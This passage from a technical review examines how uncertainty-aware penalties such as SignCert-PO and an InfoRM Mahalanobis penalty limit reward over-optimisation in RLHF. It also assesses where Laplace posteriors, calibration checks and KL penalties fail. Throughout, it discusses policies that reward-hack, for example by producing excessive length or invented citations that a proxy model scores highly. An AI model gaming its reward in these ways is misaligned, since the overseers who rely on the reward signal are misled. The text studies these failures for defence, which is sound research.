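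The Pythia 1B policies in the first row ranked in the same order when the judge was Gemma 3 27B, a model unrelated to the policies and the gold models. Their win rates were lower, at 13.3% for Dr.GRPO, 25.1% for AdvPO and 43.7% for SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO added negligible computation. A training step took about 7.5 seconds with either SignCert-PO or Dr.GRPO and 10.9 seconds with AdvPO.

Much of the 39-point gain in that row comes from preventing a late collapse. At their best checkpoints, Dr.GRPO reached a win rate of 55.8% and SignCert-PO reached 62.1%, so a developer who could stop at the right moment would gain only about 6 points from the method. SignCert-PO's final win rate stays within about 2 points of its best, which makes the stopping point matter less. Repeatedly retraining the reward model to suit the policy's current responses came close to SignCert-PO, giving Dr.GRPO a final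 win rate of 57.6%. Adding SignCert-PO to this retraining raised the rate to 62.3%.

SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher gold reward and win rate than Dr.GRPO.

### Scale, data and tuning

The gain on summaries was much smaller for the larger models, at 8 points for Pythia 2.8B and 1 point for Qwen2.5 3B. A single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 1-billion-parameter proxy gave a win rate of 89.0% with SignCert-PO and 87.3% without. Ono and colleagues suggest that small reward models need the guard more because they lose accuracy sooner as the policy changes. These win rates were also closer to 100%, so there was less room for improvement.

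More preference data could help more than the guard does. The first column below gives the approximate number of preference pairs used to train the proxy, and each SignCert-PO figure is the best result across six values of q. Results in every row except the top one come from single runs.

| Preference pairs | Pythia 1B: Dr.GRPO | Pythia 1B: SignCert-PO | Qwen2.5 1.5B: Dr.GRPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B: SignCert-PO |
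|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| 580,000 | 63.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| 1.2 million | 55.3% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 56.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For Qwen2.5, using five times as many pairs raised the win rate by almost 28 points without any guard. For Pythia, the gain from SignCert-PO was largest with the fewest pairs but didn't shrink steadily as the number of pairs grew, and with 2.3 million pairs SignCert-PO did worse than Dr.GRPO at every value of q. Ono and colleagues attribute the weaker results at that size to an overfitted proxy. The paper's claim that the method does no harm when the reward model is already reliable holds for Qwen2.5, but the Pythia results don't clearly support it.

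The team chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts. This treats the methods equally, but it uses information that a developer wouldn't have. The choice of q matters a great deal for SignCert-PO. With 116,000 pairs, the Pythia policy's win rate was 20.3% at q = 0.1, 30.1% at 0.2 and 60.0% at 0.4. The Qwen2.5 policy's win rate fell from 66.0% at q = 0.1 to 60.1% at 0.4 and 53.6% at 0.5. A developer who used Pythia's best setting for Qwen2.5 would have got a win rate about 7 points lower than with ordinary training.

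Choosing q by proxy accuracy on the policy's own responses wouldn't have led to the right setting either. With 116,000 pairs, that accuracy was highest at q = 0.5 for both models, but neither had its best win rate there.

### How much comes from uncertainty about the head

Ono and colleagues separated the two parts of the radius by replacing |A|/‖h − h̄‖ with |A|/‖w₀‖, which ignores how far a response's features lie from the group's average. The size of every advantage in a batch then falls by the same amount. For Pythia 1B on the summaries, this version reached 54.3%, compared with 21.0% for Dr.GRPO and 60.0% for the full method.

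About 33 of the 39 points therefore come from discounting or reversing small advantages. Accounting for uncertainty in the head adds 5.7 points, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.5 over three runs. Measurements of the weights fit this result, since the size of the advantage varied strongly between the least and most heavily weighted responses, while the distance ‖h − h̄‖ varied little.

This is still the paper's cleanest evidence that accounting for uncertainty about the head helps, though only for one small policy and one task. It doesn't test a posterior, because the radius uses no information about which directions the preferences cover. The ablations also don't include a version in which the factor can't go below zero, so it's unclear whether reversing updates works better than ignoring them.

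### A penalty from the starting policy's features

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (October 2025) arrives at a similar penalty from observations of reward hacking. Its reward model, InfoRM, passes the backbone's output through an information bottleneck, a small layer of 128 or 256 features trained to keep what predicts preferences and discard the rest. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had features far from those of the starting policy's responses. The team therefore subtracted a multiple γ of

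√((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features of the starting policy's responses. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, counts a departure as large if the starting policy's responses rarely vary in that direction.

An appendix derives the penalty as a worst-case reward. It assumes a linear head and considers an ellipsoid of possible heads, whose shape depends on the feature differences within training pairs, as in a Laplace posterior but without the factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). If the two responses in each pair were independent draws from the starting policy, and the features averaged zero, the matrix of differences would be about twice the matrix of single responses. The starting policy's covariance could then replace the preference data. Taking the worst head for each response gives r minus a multiple of √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h), and replacing h with h − μ gives the final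 formula.

Several steps hold only approximately. Two responses to one prompt aren't independent, because they share the prompt. Like AdvPO's M, Σ counts features that never differ within a pair, such as the topic of the prompt. The appendix treats one worst head for the whole policy as equivalent to a separate worst head for each response, but Zhang and colleagues' result on pessimism contradicts this. InfoRM computes the reward with a small non-linear network instead of a linear head. Because Σ is an average, the penalty doesn't shrink as developers collect more preferences, whereas a posterior standard deviation would. The penalty measures distance from the starting policy more directly than uncertainty about the reward.

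The penalty improved training. The team ran PPO with the InfoRM reward model, with and without the penalty, on four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the results. On two sets of prompts about harmful requests, the penalised policies won 35% to 45% of comparisons and lost 16% to 24%. On two sets of general requests, they won 26% to 34% and lost 19% to 28%. Both policies in each comparison had the same reward model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, but not the effect of uncertainty about the reward head.

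A tuned KL penalty, which also limits movement from the starting policy, did nearly as well as the Mahalanobis penalty on the harmful requests. With Llama 2 7B, the Mahalanobis penalty beat it by 30.0% to 24.2% on one set and 31.5% to 27.3% on the other. On general requests from Anthropic's data, the Mahalanobis penalty won by 57.0% to 13.0%, probably because the KL penalty also discouraged useful changes.

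The penalty may not work with ordinary reward models. The team found that, in the features of a standard reward model, responses far from the starting policy's were often normal, and distance didn't reliably identify reward hacking. They conclude that the penalty is suitable only for features that have passed through the bottleneck.

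## Whether the normal approximation holds in large models

Every penalty or worst case built on a Laplace posterior takes its spread from H⁻¹. If the errors in that spread differ between familiar and unfamiliar responses, tuning the penalty strength k can't correct them. H⁻¹ gives the right spread if the posterior is close to normal, if H correctly measures the evidence in the preference pairs, and if the backbone's features would stay the same with different data. All three conditions are harder to meet in large reward models, and some of the resulting errors make the spread too large while others make it too small.

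### How many pairs a normal shape needs

Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, proved how the error of a Laplace approximation grows with the number of weights d and shrinks with the number of data points n. The error is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For an idealised logistic regression with independent normal features, this distance is proportional to d/√n once d²/n is small. In general, then, the approximation is accurate only if n is much larger than d². In simulations of ordinary logistic regression with 5 to 80 features, the main part of the error levelled off as d grew when n was 2d² and shrank when n was d^2.5, as the theory predicts.

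The table applies this rule to reward heads of realistic size.

| Weights in the head | d/√n with 60,000 pairs | d/√n with 26 million pairs | Pairs at which n = d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.20 | 1 million |
| 4,096 | 16.7 | 0.80 | 17 million |
| 8,192 | 33.4 | 1.61 | 67 million |

The proof does not give the constant of proportionality, so these numbers are not the distances themselves, which never exceed 1. Still, only the smallest head with the largest dataset clearly has enough pairs for the normal approximation to hold. A head with 4,096 weights trained on 60,000 pairs would need about 280 times as many pairs just to reach n = d².

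Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, derived upper bounds that an analyst can compute from the data at hand. When the other terms are negligible, their bound on the total variation distance is about

√3 · tr(J⁻¹) · M / (4√(μn)),

where J is H/n, tr(J⁻¹) is the sum of the diagonal entries of its inverse, μ is its smallest curvature in any direction, and M limits the third derivative of the average loss near the MAP estimate. Suppose a head has 4,096 weights, J has a curvature of 0.2 in every direction, and M is 0.1. The formula gives 8.1 for 60,000 pairs, which says nothing about a distance that can't exceed 1, and 0.39 for 26 million.

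A bound on total variation doesn't limit the error in a mean or a variance, so Kasprzak and colleagues bound those errors separately. In the same example with 26 million pairs, the variance of √n · w is 5 in every direction, but the bound on its error is about 500. Upper bounds like these can be much larger than the true error, so a large value doesn't show whether the approximation is good or bad. The theorems also assume that the loss without the prior has a single minimum. That loss has no minimum if some w ranks every training pair correctly, and it has many minima if the pairs never differ along some direction.

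### The error in a single margin

A guard against over-optimisation uses one margin at a time, and each margin can be nearly right even if the distributions over all the weights barely overlap. Katsevich's formula for the gap between the posterior mean and the MAP estimate shows how this happens. For a reward head, the gap is approximately

½ H⁻¹ Σ σ(m)(1 − σ(m))(2σ(m) − 1)(uᵀH⁻¹u) u.

For a head with 4,096 independent normal features, 60,000 pairs, a weak prior, and margins with a standard deviation of 1, the formula lengthens w* by about 7%. The posterior's standard deviation along w* is about 1% of its length, so the posterior mean lies more than six standard deviations from the MAP estimate. But this multiplies every margin by 1.07, which changes no ranking. These figures are rough because the example is outside the range where Katsevich's error bounds apply.

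The error in the spread is smaller. The Laplace approximation computes the curvature factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) at the fitted margin, although the margin varies under the posterior. Near a margin of 0, this factor is about 1/4 − m²/16, so if the margins of the training pairs have posterior variance s², the average factor is smaller than 1/4 by a fraction s²/4. With independent features of variance 1 and margins near 0, s² is about 4d/n, so the Laplace approximation overstates the curvature by a fraction of about d/n. For 4,096 weights and 60,000 pairs, this makes the standard deviation about 3% too small. Katsevich's general upper bound on the covariance error is of order d²/n, which is about 280 here, so it does not rule out a much larger error.

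The normal approximation is less accurate for features that differ in only a few pairs, because their posterior is skewed. In the earlier example, where one response won nine of ten comparisons under a flat prior, the Laplace standard deviation was too small. But the approximation also overstates the probability that the margin is negative, giving 1.9% when the exact value is 0.2%. The exact posterior has 61% of its probability above the mode, compared with 50% for a normal distribution. A method that discounts updates by the probability of a wrong sign would therefore be too cautious about this comparison.

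A prior makes the posterior more nearly normal, because it adds to the second derivatives of L but does not change the third derivatives, which cause the skew. If a feature differs in two pairs and the response with more of it wins both, λ = 1 gives a Laplace standard deviation of 0.83 and a 21% probability that its weight has the wrong sign, compared with exact values of 0.85 and 20%. In a direction with no data, the posterior equals the prior and is exactly normal. The normal shape therefore seems a minor source of error for a reward head with a sensible prior, whereas the other assumptions can change the spread severalfold.

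### Curvature that fades as margins grow

Pairs with large margins add little curvature to H. The table shows the effect on one weight when 100 training pairs differ by 1 in that weight's feature and most of their margin comes from other features.

| Margin of the pairs | σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) | Standard deviation, λ = 1 | Standard deviation, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
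| 3 | 0.045 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.96 | 3.15 |

At a margin of 0, the choice of λ hardly matters. At a margin of 5, the 100 pairs together add less curvature than a prior with λ = 1. At a margin of 7, the prior determines nearly all of the posterior's spread.

More data narrows the Laplace posterior only slowly if the labels all agree. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ by 1 in a single feature, and the response with more of it always wins. At the MAP estimate, the prior precision λ times the weight w* equals the sum of 1 − σ(m) over the pairs, where m is the margin. Each pair adds σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) to the curvature, which is almost the same as 1 − σ(m) when margins are large. The data's curvature is therefore about λw*, and the total is about λ(1 + w*). But w* grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. With λ = 1, the posterior standard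 deviation is 0.49 after 100 pairs, 0.35 after 10,000 and 0.28 after a million. With a million evenly split pairs, it would be 0.002.

The posterior's wide spread is correct if people really are this unanimous, but too wide if the margins are large only because the reward model has overfitted. In that case, new pairs would have smaller margins and more surprising labels, and H computed from them would show more curvature.

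In the extreme case of overfitting, the data's contribution to H vanishes and H becomes λI. The spread of a margin is then ‖u‖/√λ, which is proportional to the distance between the two responses' features. For a group-relative advantage, the number of standard deviations from zero, z, becomes √λ times SignCert-PO's radius Δ. The posterior version of SignCert-PO would then rank responses exactly as the original does, and computing H from the preference data would add nothing. An overfitted model therefore exaggerates the spread in familiar directions and leaves it unchanged in unfamiliar ones, so the guard loses the contrast between them that it depends on.

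### Correlated features

The features of a large backbone usually vary together, so the training pairs differ mostly along a small number of directions. As an illustration, suppose the variance of the feature differences is 1 along the leading direction and 1/i² along the i-th. With 60,000 pairs and an average factor of 0.2, the curvature from the data is

c_i = 12,000 / i².

The curvature from the data, c, falls below the curvature from the prior, λ = 1, after about 110 directions. Summing c/(c + λ), the data's share of the total curvature in each direction, gives an effective number of weights. For a head with 4,096 weights, this is about 170. It would be about 30 if every pair had a margin of 5.

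This makes the normal approximation more plausible, because Katsevich cites earlier bounds that depend on an effective dimension of this kind instead of d. The square of 170 is about half of 60,000, while the square of 4,096 is about 280 times 60,000. But Katsevich also notes that the effective dimension is of the same order as d in many standard problems, so a developer would need to compute it for their own reward head.

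Correlation makes the guard's estimate of spread depend more heavily on λ. In the example, the prior determines most of the uncertainty in more than 3,900 directions, and small differences along them add up. If two responses differ by 0.02 in each of these directions, the margin between them has a standard deviation of about 1.2 when λ = 1 and about 10 when λ = 0.01. The training data can't show which standard deviation is closer to the truth. If the true reward hardly depends on these directions, both standard deviations are too large and the guard penalises harmless variety. If a few of the directions matter a great deal, a prior that treats all directions alike makes the spread too small in those few, where a policy could do damage.

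### What a fixed backbone leaves out

A backbone trained on a different sample of preferences would produce different features, an uncertainty that H⁻¹ leaves out.

In a linearised network, a Laplace posterior over the head alone never gives a larger spread in predicted reward than one over all the weights, if both use the same λ and training pairs. The posterior over all the weights is a joint normal distribution. Holding the backbone at its trained values conditions this distribution on those values, and conditioning never increases a normal distribution's variance.

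Ono and colleagues prove a similar result for the distance by which a reward model's weights must move to flip the sign of an advantage. Let g be the gradient of the advantage A with respect to the backbone's weights. To first order, the radius for the whole network is

|A| / √(‖h − h̄‖² + ‖g‖²).

The radius for the head has the same formula without ‖g‖², so it is never smaller. This holds whether or not the developer trained the backbone on the preferences. The two radii can still rank responses differently, as this example shows.

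| Response | Advantage | ‖h − h̄‖ | ‖g‖ | Radius, head only | Radius, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Q | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Judged by the head alone, P has the more reliable sign. Once the backbone can move too, Q does.

To see how often the order holds in practice, Ono and colleagues sampled eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. They added random noise to every weight of the reward model, with a standard deviation of 10% of the typical weight in each matrix, and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign over ten draws. The rank correlation between this rate and the head-only radius was 0.72, and 0.67 when they added noise to the input embeddings instead. The correlation for whole-model noise stayed stable as the policy trained, under both ordinary training and SignCert-PO.

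These correlations suggest that a guard based on the head ranks many responses correctly even though its spread is too small. But they overstate the contribution of the head's geometry, because a large advantage tends to keep its sign under any kind of noise. Ranking by |A| alone might have done nearly as well, since most of SignCert-PO's benefit in the earlier ablation came from the size of the advantage. The noise also had the same relative size in every matrix, whereas a posterior would allow more movement in directions the data don't constrain. The test covers only one small reward model, so it can't show whether the ranking holds in larger ones.

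### Using the same pairs twice

Most reward models learn their features and their reward head from the same pairs. A developer who then computes H from those pairs treats the labels as new evidence about w, although the backbone was already trained on them.

Suppose a backbone has memorised the labels of 100 training pairs, so that one feature is always higher by 1 for the preferred response. On new pairs, the feature is unrelated to preference, so its correct weight is 0. Fitted to the 100 training pairs with λ = 1, the Laplace posterior gives the feature a weight of 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49, which puts the correct weight almost seven standard deviations away. If the developer had fitted the head on 100 new pairs, the feature would have been higher for the preferred response in about half of them, and the posterior mean would have been close to 0 with a standard deviation of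 0.20.

The standard deviation is larger when computed from the memorised pairs than from new pairs, because confident predictions reduce the curvature. It is still far too small to account for the error in the weight. A developer who checked only whether the standard deviation had grown could therefore mistake a result of overfitting for appropriate uncertainty. A guard that subtracts one standard deviation from this feature's effect would still add 2.9 points of reward per unit of the feature.

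Fitting the posterior on pairs that weren't used to train the backbone avoids using the same data twice. Setting aside a tenth of 60,000 pairs would leave only 6,000 to fit the head's 4,096 weights, so the prior would have more influence. Another option is to fit a new head on an existing reward model's backbone, using separately collected preferences that don't overlap with the backbone's training data. Either way, the posterior still omits uncertainty about the backbone.

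### Cruder curvature for bigger models

A posterior that covers the backbone or its adapters could restore some of the missing uncertainty. Unlike a posterior over the reward head alone, it requires an approximate H, and each approximation distorts the spread differently.

- **A diagonal matrix** gives too little spread to unfamiliar combinations of features, as in the earlier example of length and detail.
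- **Separate blocks for each layer** have the same weakness between layers. If two layers both affected the training margins in the same way, the data determine their joint effect but not how it divides between them. Treating the layers as independent understates the uncertainty about a response that moves them in opposite directions.
- **A low-rank matrix** keeps only the leading directions of the data's curvature and uses the prior for the rest, so its spread is never too small compared with the full H. In the example with c_i = 12,000/i², keeping ten directions raises the standard deviation in the eleventh from 0.10 to 1.

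A reward head doesn't need any of these shortcuts. Even with 8,192 weights, H has 67 million entries and takes up about 270 megabytes.

Another way to check the approximation is to add pairs and see whether the spread shrinks as H predicts. The variance should fall as 1/n in directions the pairs cover, because the data's curvature there grows in proportion to n, and should stay at the prior's value in directions they don't cover. In the two-feature example with λ = 1, going from 100 pairs to 10,000 reduces the first weight's standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.02 and leaves the second's at 1.

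Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction for a linearised Laplace posterior in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, using 5 to 500 training points and the full covariance. The curvature grew linearly with the number of points, and the output variance approached the 1/n trend for every prior precision from 0.001 to 1. This confirms the formula in the easy case, where the data soon cover every direction that matters.

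The same study found a different result in a language model. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on increasing amounts of data and used Laplace-LoRA to compute its uncertainty. On a dataset of paired questions from Quora, the uncertainty did not change as the amount of data increased. They suggest that the model had already seen so much text in pretraining that the fine-tuning data made little difference.

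That explanation is incomplete because the Laplace covariance contains no term for the pretraining data. Pretraining can affect the covariance only through the gradients and the model's confidence. If the model was confident from the start, each fine-tuning example added little curvature, and the prior may have determined the spread at every dataset size. The curve would then be flat because of λ, regardless of what the model had learned.

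Rosso and colleagues' main measure of uncertainty may also have hidden changes, because it compares predicted probabilities, which barely move when a prediction is close to 0 or 1. They show that the variance of a probability p is roughly p²(1 − p)² times the variance of the margin. The same variance in the margin produces about 1,400 times less variance in the probability at a margin of 5 than at a margin of 0. A guard that penalises rewards should use the variance of the margin, which doesn't have this problem.

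The Phi-2 result concerns adapters and a classification task, so it doesn't show that a reward head's posterior would behave the same way. A developer can test a reward head with little compute by calculating H from a tenth of the pairs and again from all of them. The standard deviation should fall by a factor of about three in directions where c/(c + λ) is close to 1. If it hardly falls for the responses the policy is producing, their standard deviation comes from the prior, and more data of the same kind won't improve it.

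## Whether the uncertainty is right where the policy goes

A developer can check a posterior without any theory about its shape by comparing its predictions with held-out preferences. Reward models with uncertainty estimates do fairly well on such checks when the test responses are ordinary. But policy training pushes responses towards higher scores, so a good result on a fixed test set may not hold as training continues.

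### Calibration on a fixed test set

An early study, Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), used ensembles trained on resampled data and measured expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* extends such measurements to four methods and a much wider range of models. The methods are the Bayesian linear head described earlier, an ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen backbone, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout, which estimates uncertainty from how much the reward varies over 20 repetitions with random features switched off.

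The base models were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The team used adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench.

Each method gives a range for each reward in a pair. Combining the top of the first range with the bottom of the second, and then the reverse, gives upper and lower limits on the win probability. The bound error measures how far observed frequencies fall outside these limits. For the two models the team examined most closely, Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, calibration error was below 0.1 and bound error below 0.01 with every method. Across all models, calibration error was typically below 0.1 and bound error below 0.04, but the bound error of the small-network ensemble rose sharply at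 32 billion parameters.

The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the small-network ensemble on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. The backbone mattered more than the method, and as noted earlier, backbones taken from existing reward models had an advantage. The Skywork backbones had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

These calibration errors are low partly because the team accepted only settings with a calibration error of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01 on validation pairs. Both thresholds are also easy to meet. The evaluation counts every pair in both orders, so a model that predicts 50% for everything has a calibration error of zero, and the smaller models' predictions did cluster around 50%. A range of 5% to 95% for every pair would give a bound error of zero. The ranges extended half a standard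 deviation either side of the mean for the Bayesian head but two standard deviations for dropout and the small networks, so the results don't show whether one posterior standard deviation is the right size.

Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the team attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The team's own breakdown only partly supports this, because confident errors became rarer with size, though more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. The scoring formula also penalises confident errors more heavily as accuracy rises, so part of the flattening could come from the score itself. If 5% of predictions are confident errors, they lower the score by 0.11 points at 70% accuracy and by 0.18 at 90%.

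The team trained no policies, a deliberate choice to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning.

### When the policy chooses the test cases

The average error can be low even when a small group of responses has large errors, and a search for high rewards tends to find that group. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses have a flaw that the reward model scores highly. The model gives each of these responses a 95% chance of beating a reference answer, but people prefer them only 30% of the time. If all its other predictions are perfectly calibrated, the calibration error on randomly chosen responses is at most 0.0065.

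If the flawed responses also have the highest rewards, best-of-100 returns one whenever the sample contains one, which happens 63% of the time. The average gap between prediction and outcome for the chosen responses is then about 0.4, rising to almost 0.65 with 500 samples.

Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data, has a similar weakness, although it doesn't assume a normal posterior. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict several quantiles of the ratings a response might receive. For each held-out response, they count how many neighbouring bands between quantiles are needed to cover the actual rating. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90%, the 900th smallest count sets the number of bands for every new response. At least 90% of new ratings then fall inside their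 intervals, provided the new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

Selecting high-scoring responses breaks that condition even if the policy never changes. In the earlier example where true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an interval of 1.64 either side of the score contains the true reward of a random response 90% of the time. This falls to about 43% for the highest-scoring of 100 responses and about 7% for the highest-scoring of 10,000. Intervals from a correct posterior would still cover 90%, because their centres shrink towards the prior mean. Pan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and accurate quantiles, coverage holds for almost every individual response under the training distribution, but a policy can concentrate on the exceptions.

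The team tested the method on three datasets of rated responses. On the half of the UltraFeedback responses with the least uncertainty, the model explained 79.4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 77.0% for the best rival method. The team states in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they ran experiments only on fixed datasets. They warn that severe distribution shift during policy training could make the intervals less reliable.

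Ono and colleagues tracked the accuracy of reward models during policy training, but not their coverage. At regular intervals, they checked how often the proxy and gold models agreed on which of two responses from the current policy was better. Under Dr.GRPO, agreement for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia proxy fell towards 50% as KL divergence grew, and averaged 52.9% over the run. The share of advantages with the wrong sign also increased. With SignCert-PO at its best setting, agreement averaged 62.8%. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia proxy started with similar accuracy to the smaller one but lost it more slowly.

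A calibrated model that is right 53% of the time should have an average confidence of 53%, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.12. If its margins are typically about 1, the posterior standard deviation of the margin would have to be about 13 to bring the posterior-mean win probability down to 53%. With λ = 1, that would require the two responses to differ by 13 units in directions without data. Part of the fall in agreement may be harmless, because a policy's responses to one prompt can become more alike and harder to rank, but then the margins should shrink too.

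### A trend that stops

A policy can go wrong in a direction that the preference data cover thoroughly. Suppose the training responses contain 100 to 300 words, and the two responses in a pair typically differ by 100 words. Within that range, each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the true reward, but beyond 300 words, each extra 100 subtracts 0.2.

The weight on length is 0.5 per 100 words. Its posterior standard deviation is 0.009 with 60,000 pairs, λ = 1 and an average σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) of 0.22, assuming that length varies independently of the other features. The table compares longer and longer answers with a 200-word reference answer that is otherwise the same.

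| Words | Posterior-mean margin | Posterior standard deviation | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 0.03 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.07 | −0.9 |
| 1,500 | 6.5 | 0.11 | −1.9 |

At 1,500 words, the true margin is more than 70 posterior standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation grows with length, but only in proportion to the mean margin, so r − ks keeps rising unless k exceeds 57. With the variance penalty at k = 10, the penalised reward peaks about 33,000 words beyond the reference. Ten times as many pairs of the same kind would cut the standard deviation to a third and leave the mean unchanged.

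The calculation would be correct if the effect of length were linear. The no-disappointment guarantee depends on assumptions like this one, which is false outside the range of the data.

A real backbone may represent length in a more useful way. Suppose very long answers activate a second feature that was zero in every training pair, so its weight keeps the prior standard deviation of 1. If the feature has a value of 5 at 1,500 words, the standard deviation of the margin rises from 0.11 to 5, and a penalty with k = 1.3 cancels the whole apparent gain. If the value is only 1, cancelling the gain requires k = 6.5. The guard depends on how strongly the backbone separates excessive length from ordinary length.

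Changing the reward model's features can reduce the length bias they introduce. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Llama 2 7B policies trained with the bottleneck reward model wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained with a standard one. Adding the Mahalanobis penalty shortened them further.

### Unusual text with ordinary features

A reward head can't distinguish between two responses with the same features. A strange response with ordinary features therefore gets an ordinary spread, whatever λ is and however precisely the developer computes H. Researchers call this loss of distinctions feature collapse.

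Preference training does little to preserve distinctions that never helped the backbone predict a label. Suppose annotators liked answers with citations, and every citation in the training data was genuine. A feature that records whether a passage looks like a citation predicts those labels as well as one that also records whether the source exists. If the backbone keeps only the first feature, an answer with five invented citations has the same features as an otherwise identical answer with five real ones. Penalising the spread of rewards across plausible heads, or taking the worst case over them, would therefore treat the two answers alike.

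The bottleneck study gives only indirect evidence of such collapse. It found that outliers in a standard reward model's features are often normal responses, but this doesn't show that hacked responses had collapsed onto ordinary ones. The finding also rests on a visual comparison of two-dimensional plots.

For one Llama 2 policy, Mahalanobis distance in the bottleneck features clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, while the Euclidean distances of the two groups overlapped heavily. A Laplace posterior over an overfitted reward model's weights may therefore fail to flag hacked responses, because its spread is close to a Euclidean distance.

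Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source would not have revealed the difference between the two kinds of features. With Llama 2 7B, the standard and bottleneck models scored 73.6% and 73.7% on held-out helpfulness pairs, but 64.9% and 68.7% on RewardBench, which contains other kinds of comparisons.

### One reward for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single reward explains everyone's choices and treats any remaining disagreement as label noise. Uncertainty about the reward can then come only from limited data, as an appendix to *RewardUQ* explains. It therefore disappears with enough comparison pairs, however much annotators disagree.

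Suppose half the annotators put a weight of 3 on detail and the other half a weight of −1. When two responses differ by 1 unit of detail, the more detailed one wins 61% of comparisons, which implies a margin of 0.45. After 10,000 such pairs, the posterior for the weight has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The next table shows what happens as a policy adds detail.

| Difference in detail | Predicted margin | Posterior standard deviation | Predicted wins | Actual wins |
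|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 71% | 56% |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.08 | 86% | 51% |

The annotators who like detail already choose it 95% of the time at a difference of 1, so they can't choose it much more often. The others choose it less often as the difference grows. The reward head extrapolates a rising margin from the two groups' combined choices, and its posterior stays narrow throughout.

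Both groups of annotators here are reliable, but they want different things. This differs from the case Liu, Lu and Sun allow for in their penalised best-of-n, where some annotators are more careless than others.

Some reward models also learn a standard deviation for each reward, which pulls uncertain predictions towards 50%. In the example, that would help only if the standard deviation grew with the difference in detail. A network can't learn the rate of that growth from pairs that all differ by 1.

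### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors have such a tail. A policy can then reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its true reward barely changes.

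The proof relies on making rare, enormous errors slightly less rare. Suppose that under the starting policy an error exceeds t with probability 1/t².

- Raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds 20 to the average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08.
- Raising the frequency of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds 20, at a KL divergence of 0.00015.

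If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, shifting their average by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the average true reward rise without limit.

A normal posterior makes extreme errors almost impossible by assumption. The probability of an error of more than ten standard deviations is below 10⁻²³, while in the example's distribution the probability of an error above 10 is 1%. A penalty of a few posterior standard deviations would barely offset a reward that is 1,000 too high.

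The reward models the team tested showed little sign of heavy tails. Starling 7B's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, although its rewards for random strings of text were ambiguous. The team also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.4, and it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Best-of-n needs about 1.7 million samples to reach that KL divergence.

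The team points out that light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Independence also probably fails in practice. But heavy tails seem the least pressing of these problems for a linear reward head, because language models usually rescale their final features to a roughly fixed length, which bounds w · h. A moderate error that grows steadily in one direction is also enough to cause the failures with length and detail.

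### Where the growing spread helps

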